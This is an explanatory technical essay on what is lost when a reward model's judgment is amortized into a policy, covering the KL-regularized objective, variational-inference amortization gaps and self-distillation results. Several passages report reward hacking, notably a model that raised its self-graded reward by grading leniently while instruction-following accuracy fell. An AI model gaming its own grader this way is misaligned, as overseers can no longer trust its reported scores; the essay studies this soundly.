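# What is lost when a reward model is amortized into the policy it judges

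## Policies, reward models and what it means to amortize a judgment

A large language model assigns probabilities to text and answers a question by sampling from them one token, or short piece of text, at a time. A model that has only learned to continue web pages and books makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a strong model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers therefore train the model further. In the basic recipe Lambert describes, they first teach it to follow instructions, then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model to predict them, and finally adjust the original model so that its answers earn high scores from the second model.

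The policy is the model that writes the answers, and the reward model scores them. The reference policy is usually a frozen copy of the policy from just before the final training step. A reward model is one kind of verifier, meaning anything that scores a response, including a suite of software tests or an answer key. After training, the policy is often used without the reward model, which can seem unnecessary once the policy has learned to write responses that the reward model scores highly. What the separate reward model still provided depends on what exactly the policy has learned, and the place to start is the mathematics of the final training step.

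### The objective and its solution

Write r(x,y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The final step looks for the policy that maximizes, on average over prompts,

expected reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over responses drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

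The usual reason to penalize a policy for moving away from its starting point, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, where its scores deserve more trust. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, add a reason that would hold even for a flawless reward model. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie, which they call distribution collapse. They partly grant that a translator, for example, needs only the best translation, but they answer that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model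 is, and that a model's single most probable output is often poor. For the question of what a separate judge adds, the reward model's errors are probably the more important reason.

Practice varies. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, note that some recent methods for tasks with checkable answers drop the penalty to allow larger changes, while other work finds that a carefully designed penalty helps both performance and stability. With the penalty in place, the best policy for each prompt has an exact formula:

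π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

This target distribution multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Z(x) is the sum of those products over every possible response to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and β is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Target probability |
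|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.53 |

The fourth column adds up to Z ≈ 2.79. Response C goes from least likely to most likely, but A keeps a fair share because it was so likely under the reference policy. Expected reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35, and subtracting the divergence of 0.32 nats gives an objective of 1.03. A policy that always answered C would get the full reward of 2, but its divergence of 1.61 nats would reduce the objective to 0.39, which is worse than the 0.70 it would get without training. Lowering β to 0.5 weakens the divergence penalty and shifts the target to roughly 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80.

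The proof that no policy beats the target is short. As *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets it out, the objective for any candidate distribution q on a given prompt rearranges into

β log Z(x) − β · KL(q ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive, and is zero only when q equals the target. In the example, log Z is 1.03, the value of the objective found above. The policy that always answers C falls short of this by 0.64, which is exactly its divergence from the target. So a policy's total loss on that prompt is β times its divergence from the target, at least as measured by the reward model.

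### Why a policy has to imitate the target

With three responses, anyone can work out Z by hand. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible answers of 200 tokens, and nobody can add up that many terms. Weighing one finished response still takes little compute, since it only requires running the reference policy and the reward model over it and multiplying the results. Comparing two responses also takes little compute, because Z cancels from the ratio. It is much harder to draw a response with the right probability.

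A language model samples its first token before the rest of the answer exists. To sample that token with the target's probabilities, it would need the reward of every possible continuation. In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) express the correction to each token's probability in terms of the average exponentiated reward over all the ways the reference policy might finish the text. That average is as intractable as Z.

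Rejection sampling avoids the calculation. It draws a response from the reference policy, accepts it with a probability that rises with its reward, and otherwise draws again. The accepted responses follow the target distribution exactly. In the three-response example, it accepts about 38% of draws, so each accepted response takes fewer than three draws on average. But with a strict pass-or-fail verifier and a problem that the reference policy solves once in a thousand attempts, each accepted answer takes about a thousand draws, and answering the same question again takes about a thousand more.

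*BRAIN* (Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues, 2024) addresses this computational burden by training a new policy to mimic the draws that rejection sampling would have accepted. The method's full name includes the term "amortized inference". "Amortized" comes from accounting, where a firm spreads one large cost over many later uses. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) explains that a system that must solve many similar problems can learn to predict their solutions from what the problems have in common, sometimes many orders of magnitude faster than solving each one.

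"Inference" is meant literally. Korbak and colleagues read the formula for the target as Bayes' rule, in which the reference policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the target is the posterior, meaning the prior reweighted by the evidence. Training a policy on the KL-penalized objective is then variational inference, a standard technique that searches a manageable family of distributions for the member closest to a posterior that no one can sample directly. The rearranged objective shows this, since maximizing it is the same as minimizing the policy's divergence from the posterior.

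The Bayesian reading also separates defining the target from approximating it, two jobs that talk of "maximizing reward" conflates. The reward model may misrepresent what people want, in which case even a perfect approximation reproduces the mistake. Or the target may be fine and the policy may approximate it poorly, perhaps because no setting of the network's weights can represent it. (Theorists of variational inference split this second loss further, into an approximation gap and an amortization gap.) Korbak and colleagues concede that their account takes the reward model as given and offers little help in choosing training settings. The separation holds despite these limits, and it answers part of the question of what is lost. Because the reward model is part of the target's definition, a developer who discards it keeps an approximation but loses one of the things needed to measure how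 good that approximation is.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, classify reinforcement learning methods by when they optimize. An iterative method, also called direct optimization, optimizes a solution for each case it is given. For example, a chess program might search through possible moves at every turn. An amortized method instead learns a single function from cases to solutions, trained to do well on average over a set of cases. Given a new chess position, it evaluates this function to get a move. Planning algorithms are mostly direct, and methods that train a policy by reward are amortized.

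Direct optimization finds the best distribution for each prompt separately, whereas amortized optimization finds the one set of weights with the best average result over the training prompts, so improving the result on one prompt can make another worse. For a prompt unlike any in training, the learned function returns an output that hasn't been optimized at all. In general, amortized estimates are worse than the ones an iterative method finds, according to Millidge's doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), which also cites evidence that combining the two can improve on current performance. One obvious combination is to start the iterative search from the amortized estimate.

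For a language model, direct optimization means sampling many responses and letting a verifier choose among them. The amortized counterpart is a trained policy that answers in one attempt. The distinction isn't sharp, because a policy that writes out a long chain of reasoning can spend more computation on a harder prompt and may well be doing some searching. But no verifier outside the policy's own weights guides that search unless the policy has a tool such as a test suite.

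Besides any loss of accuracy, amortizing a reward model makes its mistakes harder to fix. Dai and Du observe that methods that search when answering can adopt a new verifier without retraining the generator. Suppose a company finds that its reward model has been giving high marks to confident-sounding medical advice whether or not it is right. The company can swap in a corrected model that afternoon if the reward model still screens responses in service, but it has to retrain the policy if the old model's judgments remain only in the policy's weights.

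### Three meanings of "internalizing the verifier"

People who say that a model has internalized its verifier may mean any of three things, each of which gives up something different.

The weakest claim is about behaviour, namely that the policy produces what the verifier favours. This is amortization as described so far, and it loses the chance to inspect a response and reject it. Even a policy that matches the target in the table perfectly returns response A, whose reward is zero, about 18% of the time, and nothing in the text of A marks it as a bad draw. A reward model still in use would catch every one of these draws. It could also score an answer written by a person or another model, which a policy used only to generate text cannot do.

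A policy also assigns a probability to any text, so a second meaning of amortizing a judgment is that these probabilities can serve as a score. One such score is the implicit reward, which is the scaled log-ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's. It underlies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on human preferences without a separate reward model. Pandey and colleagues remark in a footnote that the better-performing variants of DPO arguably still rely on a reward model to decide which response in a pair is preferred.

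A cruder version treats the model's confidence as a sign of quality. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) examines four such rewards, all computed from the model's own output distribution and all based on the hypothesis that confidence goes along with correctness. The table shows a case where it doesn't. If the reference policy's own log-probability is used as the reward, again with β = 1, the target squares each probability and rescales, which gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The policy moves towards A, the worst response, because A was already the most probable. This form of internalization gives up evidence from outside the policy. The implicit reward suffers less from this because preference data shaped it. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes from earlier work that rewards computed without any true answer generally cannot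 surpass rewards grounded in correctness, unless the model already covers good answers well, and that they tend to end in reward hacking or a collapse of diversity.

In the third sense, developers train the policy to judge whether a response, often its own, is right or wrong. This amortizes the judging, whereas the other two approaches amortize only the search for good responses. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trains a model to predict the labels that a rule-based verifier assigns to the model's own solutions. This training alone improves the model's solutions. The labels in that experiment still come from outside the model, and the danger appears when training no longer uses outside labels.

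Training then lacks a standard that stays fixed while the policy changes. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on its own grades of its own responses. Such a model can raise its reward by writing better responses or by grading more leniently, and the objective rewards both equally. Measured reward rose, but accuracy on IFEval, a test of instruction-following that a program can check by rule, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 training steps. A verifier with separate weights, which the policy's training cannot change, prevents the policy from raising its reward through lenient grading. The policy can then gain only by writing responses that the verifier already scores highly, though the verifier will score some of those highly by mistake.

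## What variational inference found about the amortization gap

Some of the clearest measurements of what is lost through amortization come from small image models called variational autoencoders. These models treat each image x as generated from a hidden cause z, a short list of numbers. For a handwritten digit, the numbers might describe the digit's slant and the pen's thickness. A network called the decoder maps z to a probability distribution over images. The decoder and a prior over hidden causes, p(z), together form the generative model.

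Training the model requires inferring from each image the hidden causes that probably produced it. Bayes' rule gives their posterior distribution as p(z|x) = p(x|z)p(z)/p(x). The denominator p(x) is the total probability of the image, summed over every possible hidden cause. Like Z(x) for a policy, it is usually intractable.

The simpler family that variational inference searches is often the factorized Gaussian, which gives each number in z its own bell curve and ignores any correlation between the numbers. Direct optimization would find the best means and variances separately for each image. A variational autoencoder instead trains a second network, the encoder, to output means and variances for any image in one pass.

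For any distribution q over hidden causes,

log p(x) = L[q] + KL(q ‖ p(z|x))

Sampling from q gives an estimate of L[q], the evidence lower bound, which is lower than log p(x) by exactly q's divergence from the posterior. When β is 1, a policy's loss has the same form, with log Z(x) replacing log p(x) and the target distribution replacing the posterior.

### Splitting the loss in two

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, call the whole shortfall the inference gap and ask how much of it comes from amortization. Write p for the true posterior of one image, q for the encoder's output, and q* for the distribution in the family that fits this image best. Then

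inference gap = KL(q ‖ p)

approximation gap = KL(q* ‖ p)

amortization gap = KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q* ‖ p)

The approximation gap is the error from restricting q to a particular family of distributions, and it remains even if someone optimizes q for one image alone. The amortization gap is the additional error from using a function shared across images to produce q.

Suppose the true posterior is a Gaussian over two numbers, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The best factorized Gaussian has the right centre but cannot represent the correlation, so its divergence from the posterior is 0.51 nats. If the encoder also misplaces the centre by half a unit along one axis, the total divergence rises to 0.86 nats, so the amortization gap is 0.35. A richer family of distributions could remove the 0.51 but would not by itself correct the misplaced centre.

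To find q* in practice, Cremer and colleagues set the encoder aside and optimized the means and variances for each image directly, starting from the prior and stopping once the bound no longer improved. To estimate log p(x), they computed two lower bounds on it by sampling and took the higher. Because separate optimization is slow, they used only 1,000 training images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and 100 from 3-bit CIFAR, a set of colour photographs with one bit per colour channel. These are the average gaps, in nats, for models that use a factorized Gaussian:

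| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 3-bit CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation gap | 1.43 | 3.06 | 14.75 |
| Amortization gap | 1.34 | 4.22 | 37.47 |
| Inference gap | 2.77 | 7.28 | 52.22 |

Amortization accounts for about half of the loss on MNIST and almost three quarters on CIFAR. Three datasets are weak evidence that amortization generally matters more as the data get harder. But the CIFAR gap is far too large to be measurement error, since the uncertainty in log p(x), estimated on simulated data, was about 1 nat for CIFAR and 0.1 for the other two datasets. If the image-by-image search ever stopped short of the true optimum, the real amortization gaps are larger than those in the table.

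A more flexible variational family did little to reduce the amortization gap. On CIFAR, it cut the approximation gap to 1.60 nats but left an amortization gap of 42.12 nats. Enlarging the encoder from 200 to 500 units per hidden layer helped more, reducing the factorized Gaussian's amortization gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on Fashion-MNIST.

The two remedies are hard to separate because a more flexible family usually adds trainable parameters. Cremer and colleagues froze an MNIST decoder to keep the true posteriors fixed, then trained new encoders with no hidden layers. With a factorized Gaussian, the amortization gap was 43.22 nats. They then added a normalizing flow, a series of learned, invertible transformations that turn a Gaussian into a more complicated distribution. The approximation gap fell from 1.91 to 0.43 nats, as expected, but the amortization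 gap also fell, to 12.86 nats. The flow's parameters had evidently improved amortization, as a bigger encoder would, so improvements that other researchers credited to richer families may have come partly from better amortization.

Adapting an encoder to each input can also make more efficient use of its parameters. In *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026) add a small network that adjusts the encoder's weights for each input, still in a single pass. On a toy problem with a known generative model, their system reached an average bound of about −6.40 nats with 68 parameters. An ordinary encoder of that size reached −6.84 and needed about 116 parameters to match the adaptive system. The method also improved the bound on held-out images in all three image datasets they tested, by about 0.7 nats on MNIST.

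### The generative model adapts to its encoder

The approximation gaps in the table are small partly because the decoder has learned posteriors that suit the encoder. Training adjusts both networks to raise L[q], which equals log p(x) minus the divergence of q from the true posterior. The decoder can raise L[q] by explaining the images better or by changing the posterior so that a simple q fits it.

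Cremer and colleagues found clear signs of this when they took trained MNIST models and fitted both a factorized Gaussian and a more flexible distribution to the posterior for each image. In the model trained with factorized Gaussians, the best factorized Gaussian was only 0.43 nats worse than the best flexible distribution. In the model trained with the flexible family, it was 23 nats worse, so the two models had learned very different posteriors from the same digits. Without the usual warm-up, which phases in one term of the objective at the start of training, the 23 nats shrank to 1.8. A more powerful decoder has more freedom to adapt, and going from no hidden layers to four in the decoder reduced the approximation gap from 3.90 to 1.63 nats.

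A small approximation gap therefore doesn't show that simple posteriors suit the data, since training may have steered the generative model away from posteriors the encoder cannot represent. This cannot happen in policy training with a frozen reference policy and reward model, because they fix the target distribution.

### When one function can give every answer

A larger encoder narrows the amortization gap but may not close it, however large it is. *Amortized Variational Inference* (Margossian and Blei, 2023) defines an ideal inference function as one that maps every observation to exactly the parameters that separate optimization would find. Because a function returns one output for each input, an ideal inference function can exist only if equal inputs never need different parameters. If they do, extra capacity can't close the gap.

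Margossian and Blei prove that such a function always exists for what they call simple hierarchical models, where each hidden cause produces its own observation and the cases are otherwise linked only through parameters they all share. They also prove that no other structure guarantees one, although particular models with special symmetries can still have one.

The condition is weaker than it may sound, because the right answer for one case can depend on all the data. In one of their examples, each observation x_n is a shared unknown θ plus τ times a hidden number z_n, plus noise of variance σ². The best mean for z_n is

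τ/(σ² + τ²) · (x_n − x̄)

where x̄ is the average of all the observations. The encoder never needs x̄ as an input, since x̄ is the same for every case and training can absorb it into a constant. Three learned numbers (a slope, an intercept and a variance) were enough to match separate optimization on 10,000 observations, in about a tenth of the time.

Variational autoencoders are simple hierarchical models, so an ideal function existed for every model in the table above. The gaps that Cremer and colleagues measured must therefore have come from encoders that were too small or imperfectly trained. The older definition of the amortization gap includes both causes, but Rohleff and Schropp (2026), in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, separate them. They use "amortization gap" only for the loss that remains with the encoder's best possible weights, and call the additional loss from imperfect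 training the "optimization gap".

Margossian and Blei closed the gap on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images using encoders with at least 64 units per hidden layer, but they used a different generative model and compared the two methods only on training images. *Variational autoencoder for inference of nonlinear mixed effect models* (2026) applies their theorem to models of repeated measurements on many subjects. It concludes that a sufficiently expressive encoder makes the amortization gap negligible, while the approximation gap generally remains.

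For some other models, giving the encoder more input can close the gap. In what Margossian and Blei call a saw time series, each hidden cause depends on the previous observation and then produces the next one. Two equal observations can need different answers if different values came before them, so the ideal function has to take the previous observation as well as the current one. In a simulation with 1,000 observations, an encoder with four units per hidden layer matched separate optimization when it received both. An encoder that received only the current observation still fell short with twenty units per layer.

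One more input isn't enough for a hidden Markov model. Each hidden state depends on the one before it, so every observation carries some information about every hidden state, and more about the nearby ones. Margossian and Blei argue that, in general, no function of only part of the sequence is ideal. Their counterexample is a chain of 100 observations that all equal 1, where the steps between states and the measurement noise both have variance 1. They report that the best means differ by position, but their algebra contains a slip. With the flat prior they give the starting state, every best mean is exactly 1.

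The argument holds if the starting state has a standard normal prior, which pulls it towards 0. The best means at the first three observed steps are then about 0.76, 0.91 and 0.97, and later ones approach 1. An encoder that receives a few neighbouring observations gets the same string of ones at every position, so it can't return a different mean for each. Giving it the whole sequence closes the gap, but according to Margossian and Blei, amortized inference then reduces to separate optimization.

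A gap can also arise when the encoder receives all the data but leaves needed information out of its summary. Young (2026), in *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes*, studies networks that imitate Gaussian processes, a standard method for predicting a curve, with error bars, from n known points. Each network averages features of the known points into a summary, but the correct posterior variance also depends on averages of products of those features, which the summary leaves out. In the simplest case, the resulting loss is about 1/(8n) nats, and including the products reduces it to the order of 1/n².

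Another of the three drawbacks Young describes can persist no matter how many points there are. A Gaussian process's error bars depend only on where the known points lie, but the network computes them from a summary that mixes those locations with the measured values. A developer who sees only that the amortized answers are poor cannot tell whether to enlarge the network or change the information it receives. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) offers a diagnostic that separates failures in summarizing the data from failures in the inference that follows.

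### When a weaker encoder does better

The gaps in the table are for training images. On new images, a more powerful encoder can be worse. Cremer and colleagues found that encoders overfit more than decoders did. On held-out Fashion-MNIST images, a model with a larger encoder explained the data about as well as one with a normalizing flow, but its encoder approximated the posteriors much less accurately.

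Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, argue that developers should sometimes restrict the encoder on purpose. One of their methods adds random noise to the encoder's input during training. They prove that the best encoder then maps each image to a compromise between the posteriors of nearby training images, and that more noise makes the encoder smoother. Since the generative model adapts to its encoder during training, a smoother encoder should make the generative model less likely to memorize the training set.

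On three small image datasets, suitably restricting the encoder improved test log-likelihood by roughly 0.5 to 1 nat. The test inference gap fell from 8.54 to 6.34 nats on MNIST and from 28.90 to 23.40 on Caltech 101 Silhouettes, but rose slightly on the third dataset. Restricting the encoder too much made the models underfit. On MNIST, a larger encoder than the ordinary one worsened test log-likelihood by 0.5 to 0.8 nats.

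Shu and colleagues chose datasets on which models easily overfit, so the benefit may well be smaller where data are plentiful. Their results are still evidence against treating the training-set amortization gap as a pure loss, since part of it can be necessary for the encoder to work on new cases. Cremer and colleagues also point out that an overfitted encoder is harmless when there is time to optimize each new case separately.

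### Refining a fast guess case by case

Semi-amortized inference combines the two approaches. In *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders* (2018), the encoder supplies initial means and variances for an image, and a fixed number of gradient steps then raise L[q] for that image alone. The generative model learns from the refined distribution. Training also backpropagates through the refinement steps, so the encoder learns to give starting points from which a few steps reach a good approximation. The refinement was meant to reduce the amortization gap, which could remain significant on complex datasets even with a powerful encoder.

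A simpler variant trains the encoder on the quality of its first guess and uses the refined guess to train only the generative model. It normally discards the intermediate distributions. In *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2019) average over all of them instead, which consistently gave better results than keeping only the last.

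Refinement loses some of the speed gained by amortization because each new case needs its own optimization. It also takes more memory to pass the training signal through every step. Margossian and Blei think this is justified for models with no ideal inference function, such as hidden Markov models. They also suggest testing a trained encoder by running a few steps of separate optimization and checking whether the bound improves. An improvement may mean that the encoder is too limited or that training stopped at a poor local optimum. The encoder can still be poor if the bound doesn't improve, because on a difficult problem it may take many steps for any improvement to show.

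Rohleff and Schropp correct the encoder's guess without optimizing it further. They work on models of how patients respond to drugs, where regulators care about the exact likelihood. Each patient has hidden parameters, and the encoder proposes a distribution over them, slightly widened to cover the tails. The algorithm draws K samples from this proposal and weights each by its probability under the exact model divided by its probability under the proposal. In the limit, this leaves an error of at most order 1/K, and if K grows fast enough during training, the method converges to stationary points of the exact likelihood.

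The theorem requires the encoder's outputs to stay within fixed bounds, but assumes nothing about how well the encoder has learned. A poor encoder increases the constant in front of 1/K, so the method needs more samples, and each sample requires another run of the exact model. The closest counterpart for a language model is to keep the reward model and use it to weigh the policy's finished responses.

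## The amortization gap of a policy trained on a reward model

A policy trained on a reward model has the same problem as an encoder, since one set of weights must give a suitable distribution for every input. Its losses split in much the same way. On a prompt x, the policy's score falls short of the best possible score, β log Z(x), by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*). This follows from solving the formula of the target policy, π*, for the reward and substituting the result into the objective, where the reference policy cancels. The divergence is in nats, and β converts it into units of reward.

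The best possible score, β log Z(x), depends on β. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it as a "soft" value that approaches the reference policy's average reward as β grows large and the highest available reward as β approaches zero. In the earlier example with three responses, those limits are 0.70 and 2, and the soft value is 1.03 at β = 1 and 1.31 at β = 0.5.

A developer who still has the reward model can estimate the shortfall. Dai and Du give each of the policy's responses the weight π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β) / π(y|x), and point out that every weight equals Z(x) if the policy matches the target. Otherwise the weights vary, and the policy's divergence from the target is the logarithm of their average minus the average of their logarithms. This estimate tends to be too low with few samples, and it misses any part of the target that the policy never samples.

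### Three sources of the shortfall

Let π_x be the best policy the network could represent if its weights served prompt x alone. Let π_shared be the policy with the best single set of weights for all prompts, and π the policy that training actually produces. Then, on prompt x,

approximation gap = KL(π_x ‖ π*)

amortization gap = KL(π_shared ‖ π*) − KL(π_x ‖ π*)

unfinished optimization = KL(π ‖ π*) − KL(π_shared ‖ π*)

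The three terms add up to KL(π ‖ π*). The term for unfinished optimization can be negative on a single prompt, because an incomplete run may happen to do better on that prompt than a complete one would, but it cannot be negative on average.

Korbak and colleagues warn that a language model may be unable to represent the target distribution. This limit probably matters little for a single prompt. Unlike a factorized Gaussian, which cannot represent correlations, a language model outputs a full distribution over the vocabulary at every step, and any distribution over texts can be written as a product of such distributions. With billions of weights devoted to one prompt, the model could match almost any target. If so, most of the loss that remains after thorough training should come from sharing weights across prompts.

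Supporting that argument with measurements would be expensive. Cremer and colleagues could optimize separately for each image because they only had to adjust a short list of numbers, but doing the same for a policy takes a training run per prompt. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) does something close to this by training a model on its own attempts at a single problem. A fair test would train many copies of a policy on one prompt each, with the same reward model and β, and compare their scores with those of the shared policy.

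Even then, the comparison could mislead on hard prompts, where the parallel with autoencoders fails. Separate optimization for an image can usually improve from any starting point, whereas a policy learns from the responses it samples. Suppose that the reference policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a correct answer earns a reward of 10 and β is 1. The best possible objective is 3.14, and the untrained policy scores 0.01. If training samples eight responses per step, more than 99% of the early steps contain no correct answer. Even a policy that solves the problem a quarter of the time scores at most 1.33, which is 1.80 below the optimum. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) proves more generally that any policy that puts at most a quarter of its probability on the rewarded response is far from optimal if the reward is large enough. A shared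 policy may do better on such a prompt than a copy trained on it alone, because it can use skills learned on easier prompts, and this would make the estimated amortization gap negative.

The amortization gap is also not inevitable in theory. If the reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the response, identical prompts have identical targets, so an ideal inference function exists in Margossian and Blei's sense. A policy that falls short of this function lacks capacity or training, unless the reward model also uses information that the prompt leaves out.

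### The value of an unfinished response

One weak point in the case for a small approximation gap is that a policy writes from left to right. To match the target, it needs the average exponentiated reward over the reference policy's possible endings. In units of reward, that average is the soft value of the prefix, meaning the text so far:

V(prefix) = β log E[exp(r/β)]

For an empty prefix, V is β log Z(x). For a finished response, it is just r. The target distribution multiplies the reference policy's probability for each next token by

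exp((V(prefix + token) − V(prefix)) / β)

Over a complete response, the intermediate values cancel, so the product of these factors is exp(r/β) / Z(x), matching the target formula.

Soft value differs from average reward. Suppose a policy can open a proof in two ways, equally likely under the reference policy. A cautious opening always leads to a partial answer worth 0.4. A bold opening leads to a full proof worth 2 one time in ten and otherwise earns nothing. The bold opening has the lower average reward, 0.2, but at β = 0.5 its soft value is 0.92, so the target chooses it 74% of the time. After that opening, the target completes the proof 86% of the time, compared with 10% for the reference policy. To match this, a policy must recognize early which continuations will succeed, while the verifier only has to check the proof it receives.

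Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, show how much harder it can be to generate text that meets a constraint than to check whether it does. They construct a model that first writes m random bits, which assign true or false to the m variables of a logical formula. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the text ends with the next token; otherwise it runs one token longer. Checking a finished text's length is trivial. But the total probability of the shorter texts is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^m, and computing it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Sampling texts of that length token by token requires sums of this kind. Pachet and Roy connect the result to a familiar failure, in which a language model asked for a line of exactly twelve syllables misses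 by one.

The proof covers the worst case over a broad class of models. On ordinary prompts, a trained network may estimate soft values well, especially if it can reason in writing before it answers. But for some prompts, even a large network tuned only for that one prompt probably has an approximation gap.

### Two prompts that look alike

The drawback of sharing weights is easiest to see when a policy fails to distinguish two prompts that need different answers. Suppose two programmers ask for the same function, but one uses an old version of a library and the other a new one. The version number is deep in a long configuration file, and the policy does not detect it. Response A works only with the old version and response B only with the new. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one half, and β is 1.

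| Prompt | Reward of A | Reward of B | Target probability of A | Target probability of B | Best objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.43 |
| New version | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.43 |

A policy that treats the prompts alike must answer A with the same probability p on both. Its expected reward is 2p on one prompt and 2(1 − p) on the other, which averages to 1 for any p. Moving away from 50/50 only adds divergence from the reference policy, so the best shared policy stays at 50/50 and scores 1.00, a shortfall of 0.43 nats on each prompt. This whole shortfall is amortization gap, because the network could represent either target separately and no further training would improve the shared policy.

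A verifier that runs the code with the right version can still distinguish good responses from bad ones. If it rejects every response that fails, getting a working answer takes two draws on average. To reproduce the target exactly, it should accept about 14% of failing responses, which reduces the average to 1.76 draws. In both cases, the two programmers get different answers even though the policy cannot distinguish between them.

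If a policy cannot distinguish the prompts in a group, its objective depends only on each response's average reward across the group, and the best it can do is match the target for that average. Suppose there is also a response C that works with both versions but runs slowly, so it earns 1.5 on each prompt, and suppose the reference policy now gives all three responses equal probability. With separate targets, C has a probability of 35% on either prompt. The shared policy returns C 45% of the time, because A and B each average only 1 across the two prompts. A policy can thus favor safe, generic answers because it fails to distinguish prompts, even if the reward model has no such preference.

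### Missing information and costly information

A better policy could close the gap in this example if the version number is somewhere in the prompt. If the programmer never gave it, more capacity or reasoning would not help. A verifier often has information the policy lacks, such as a private marking rubric or the result of a test on a database that the policy cannot open. The answer to a mathematics problem, however, follows from the problem itself, so the policy could work it out with enough computation. A policy that can see a program and its inputs could likewise trace the execution line by line, but it could not work out the contents of a file it has never seen.

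Experiments with self-distillation help to separate the two. In this method, a model trains to match the token probabilities of a "teacher", which is the same model with extra information in its prompt, typically a reference solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves that the best the policy can do is output the teacher's distribution averaged over what the extra information might be. The remaining loss is the conditional mutual information between the teacher's next token and the extra information, given what the policy can see. For the two library versions, this loss would be 0.33 nats rather than the 0.43 above, because self-distillation averages the log-ratio over the teacher's responses, while the reward objective averages it over the policy's.

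*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin et al., 2026) proves much the same identity and concludes that the student can never eliminate this gap, whatever its capacity. That holds when the student is missing information, but it is doubtful for reference solutions. If each problem comes with one reference solution, the problem determines the solution, and the mutual information is strictly zero. The paper treats the solution as uncertain anyway, because the student cannot derive it from the problem. This describes a weak student reasonably well, but it makes the size of the gap depend on how good the student is.

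Hossain and colleagues cut off models' attempts at mathematics problems partway and let each model continue its own attempts, with or without the reference solution. On attempts that had originally failed, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached the correct answer in 77% of continuations with the solution and 37% without it. A 4-billion-parameter model did so in 67% and 50%, so the solution's advantage fell from 40 percentage points to 17. Much of what the smaller model lacked was therefore probably hard to work out rather than unavailable to it. The comparison isn't clean, because the models continued different failed attempts, and the larger model did worse than the smaller one when both had the solution. On attempts that had originally succeeded, the solution added only 4 points for the smaller model and 2 for the larger.

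Training a policy to imitate better-informed judgments can also harm it. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 training steps and then declined. The student's divergence from the teacher dropped briefly and then levelled off near its starting value, but it fell steadily when the teacher saw only what the student saw. The student also learned to write as if it had the solution in front of it, citing a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt. In one answer, it reached a result and then doubted that result because it supposedly differed from the imaginary solution.

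A policy can also fail to learn from a perfect teacher even when it has all the information it needs. In a proof in *PAST* (2026), a response is a string of T bits, and the verifier accepts it only if all the bits are equal. The teacher is given a random bit, hidden from the student, and repeats it at every position, so it always passes. Averaged over the hidden bit, the teacher is equally likely to output 0 or 1 at each step. The student already gives those probabilities, so it learns nothing and, with ten bits, continues to pass about 0.2% of the time. Yet it could pass every time by repeating its own first bit. Training on the verifier's reward could find this strategy, because any string of equal bits earns the reward. Some failures that seem to come from missing information may therefore come from how the policy was taught.

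### A perfect copy of a flawed reward model

Everything so far measures loss against the reward model's own target, mistakes included.

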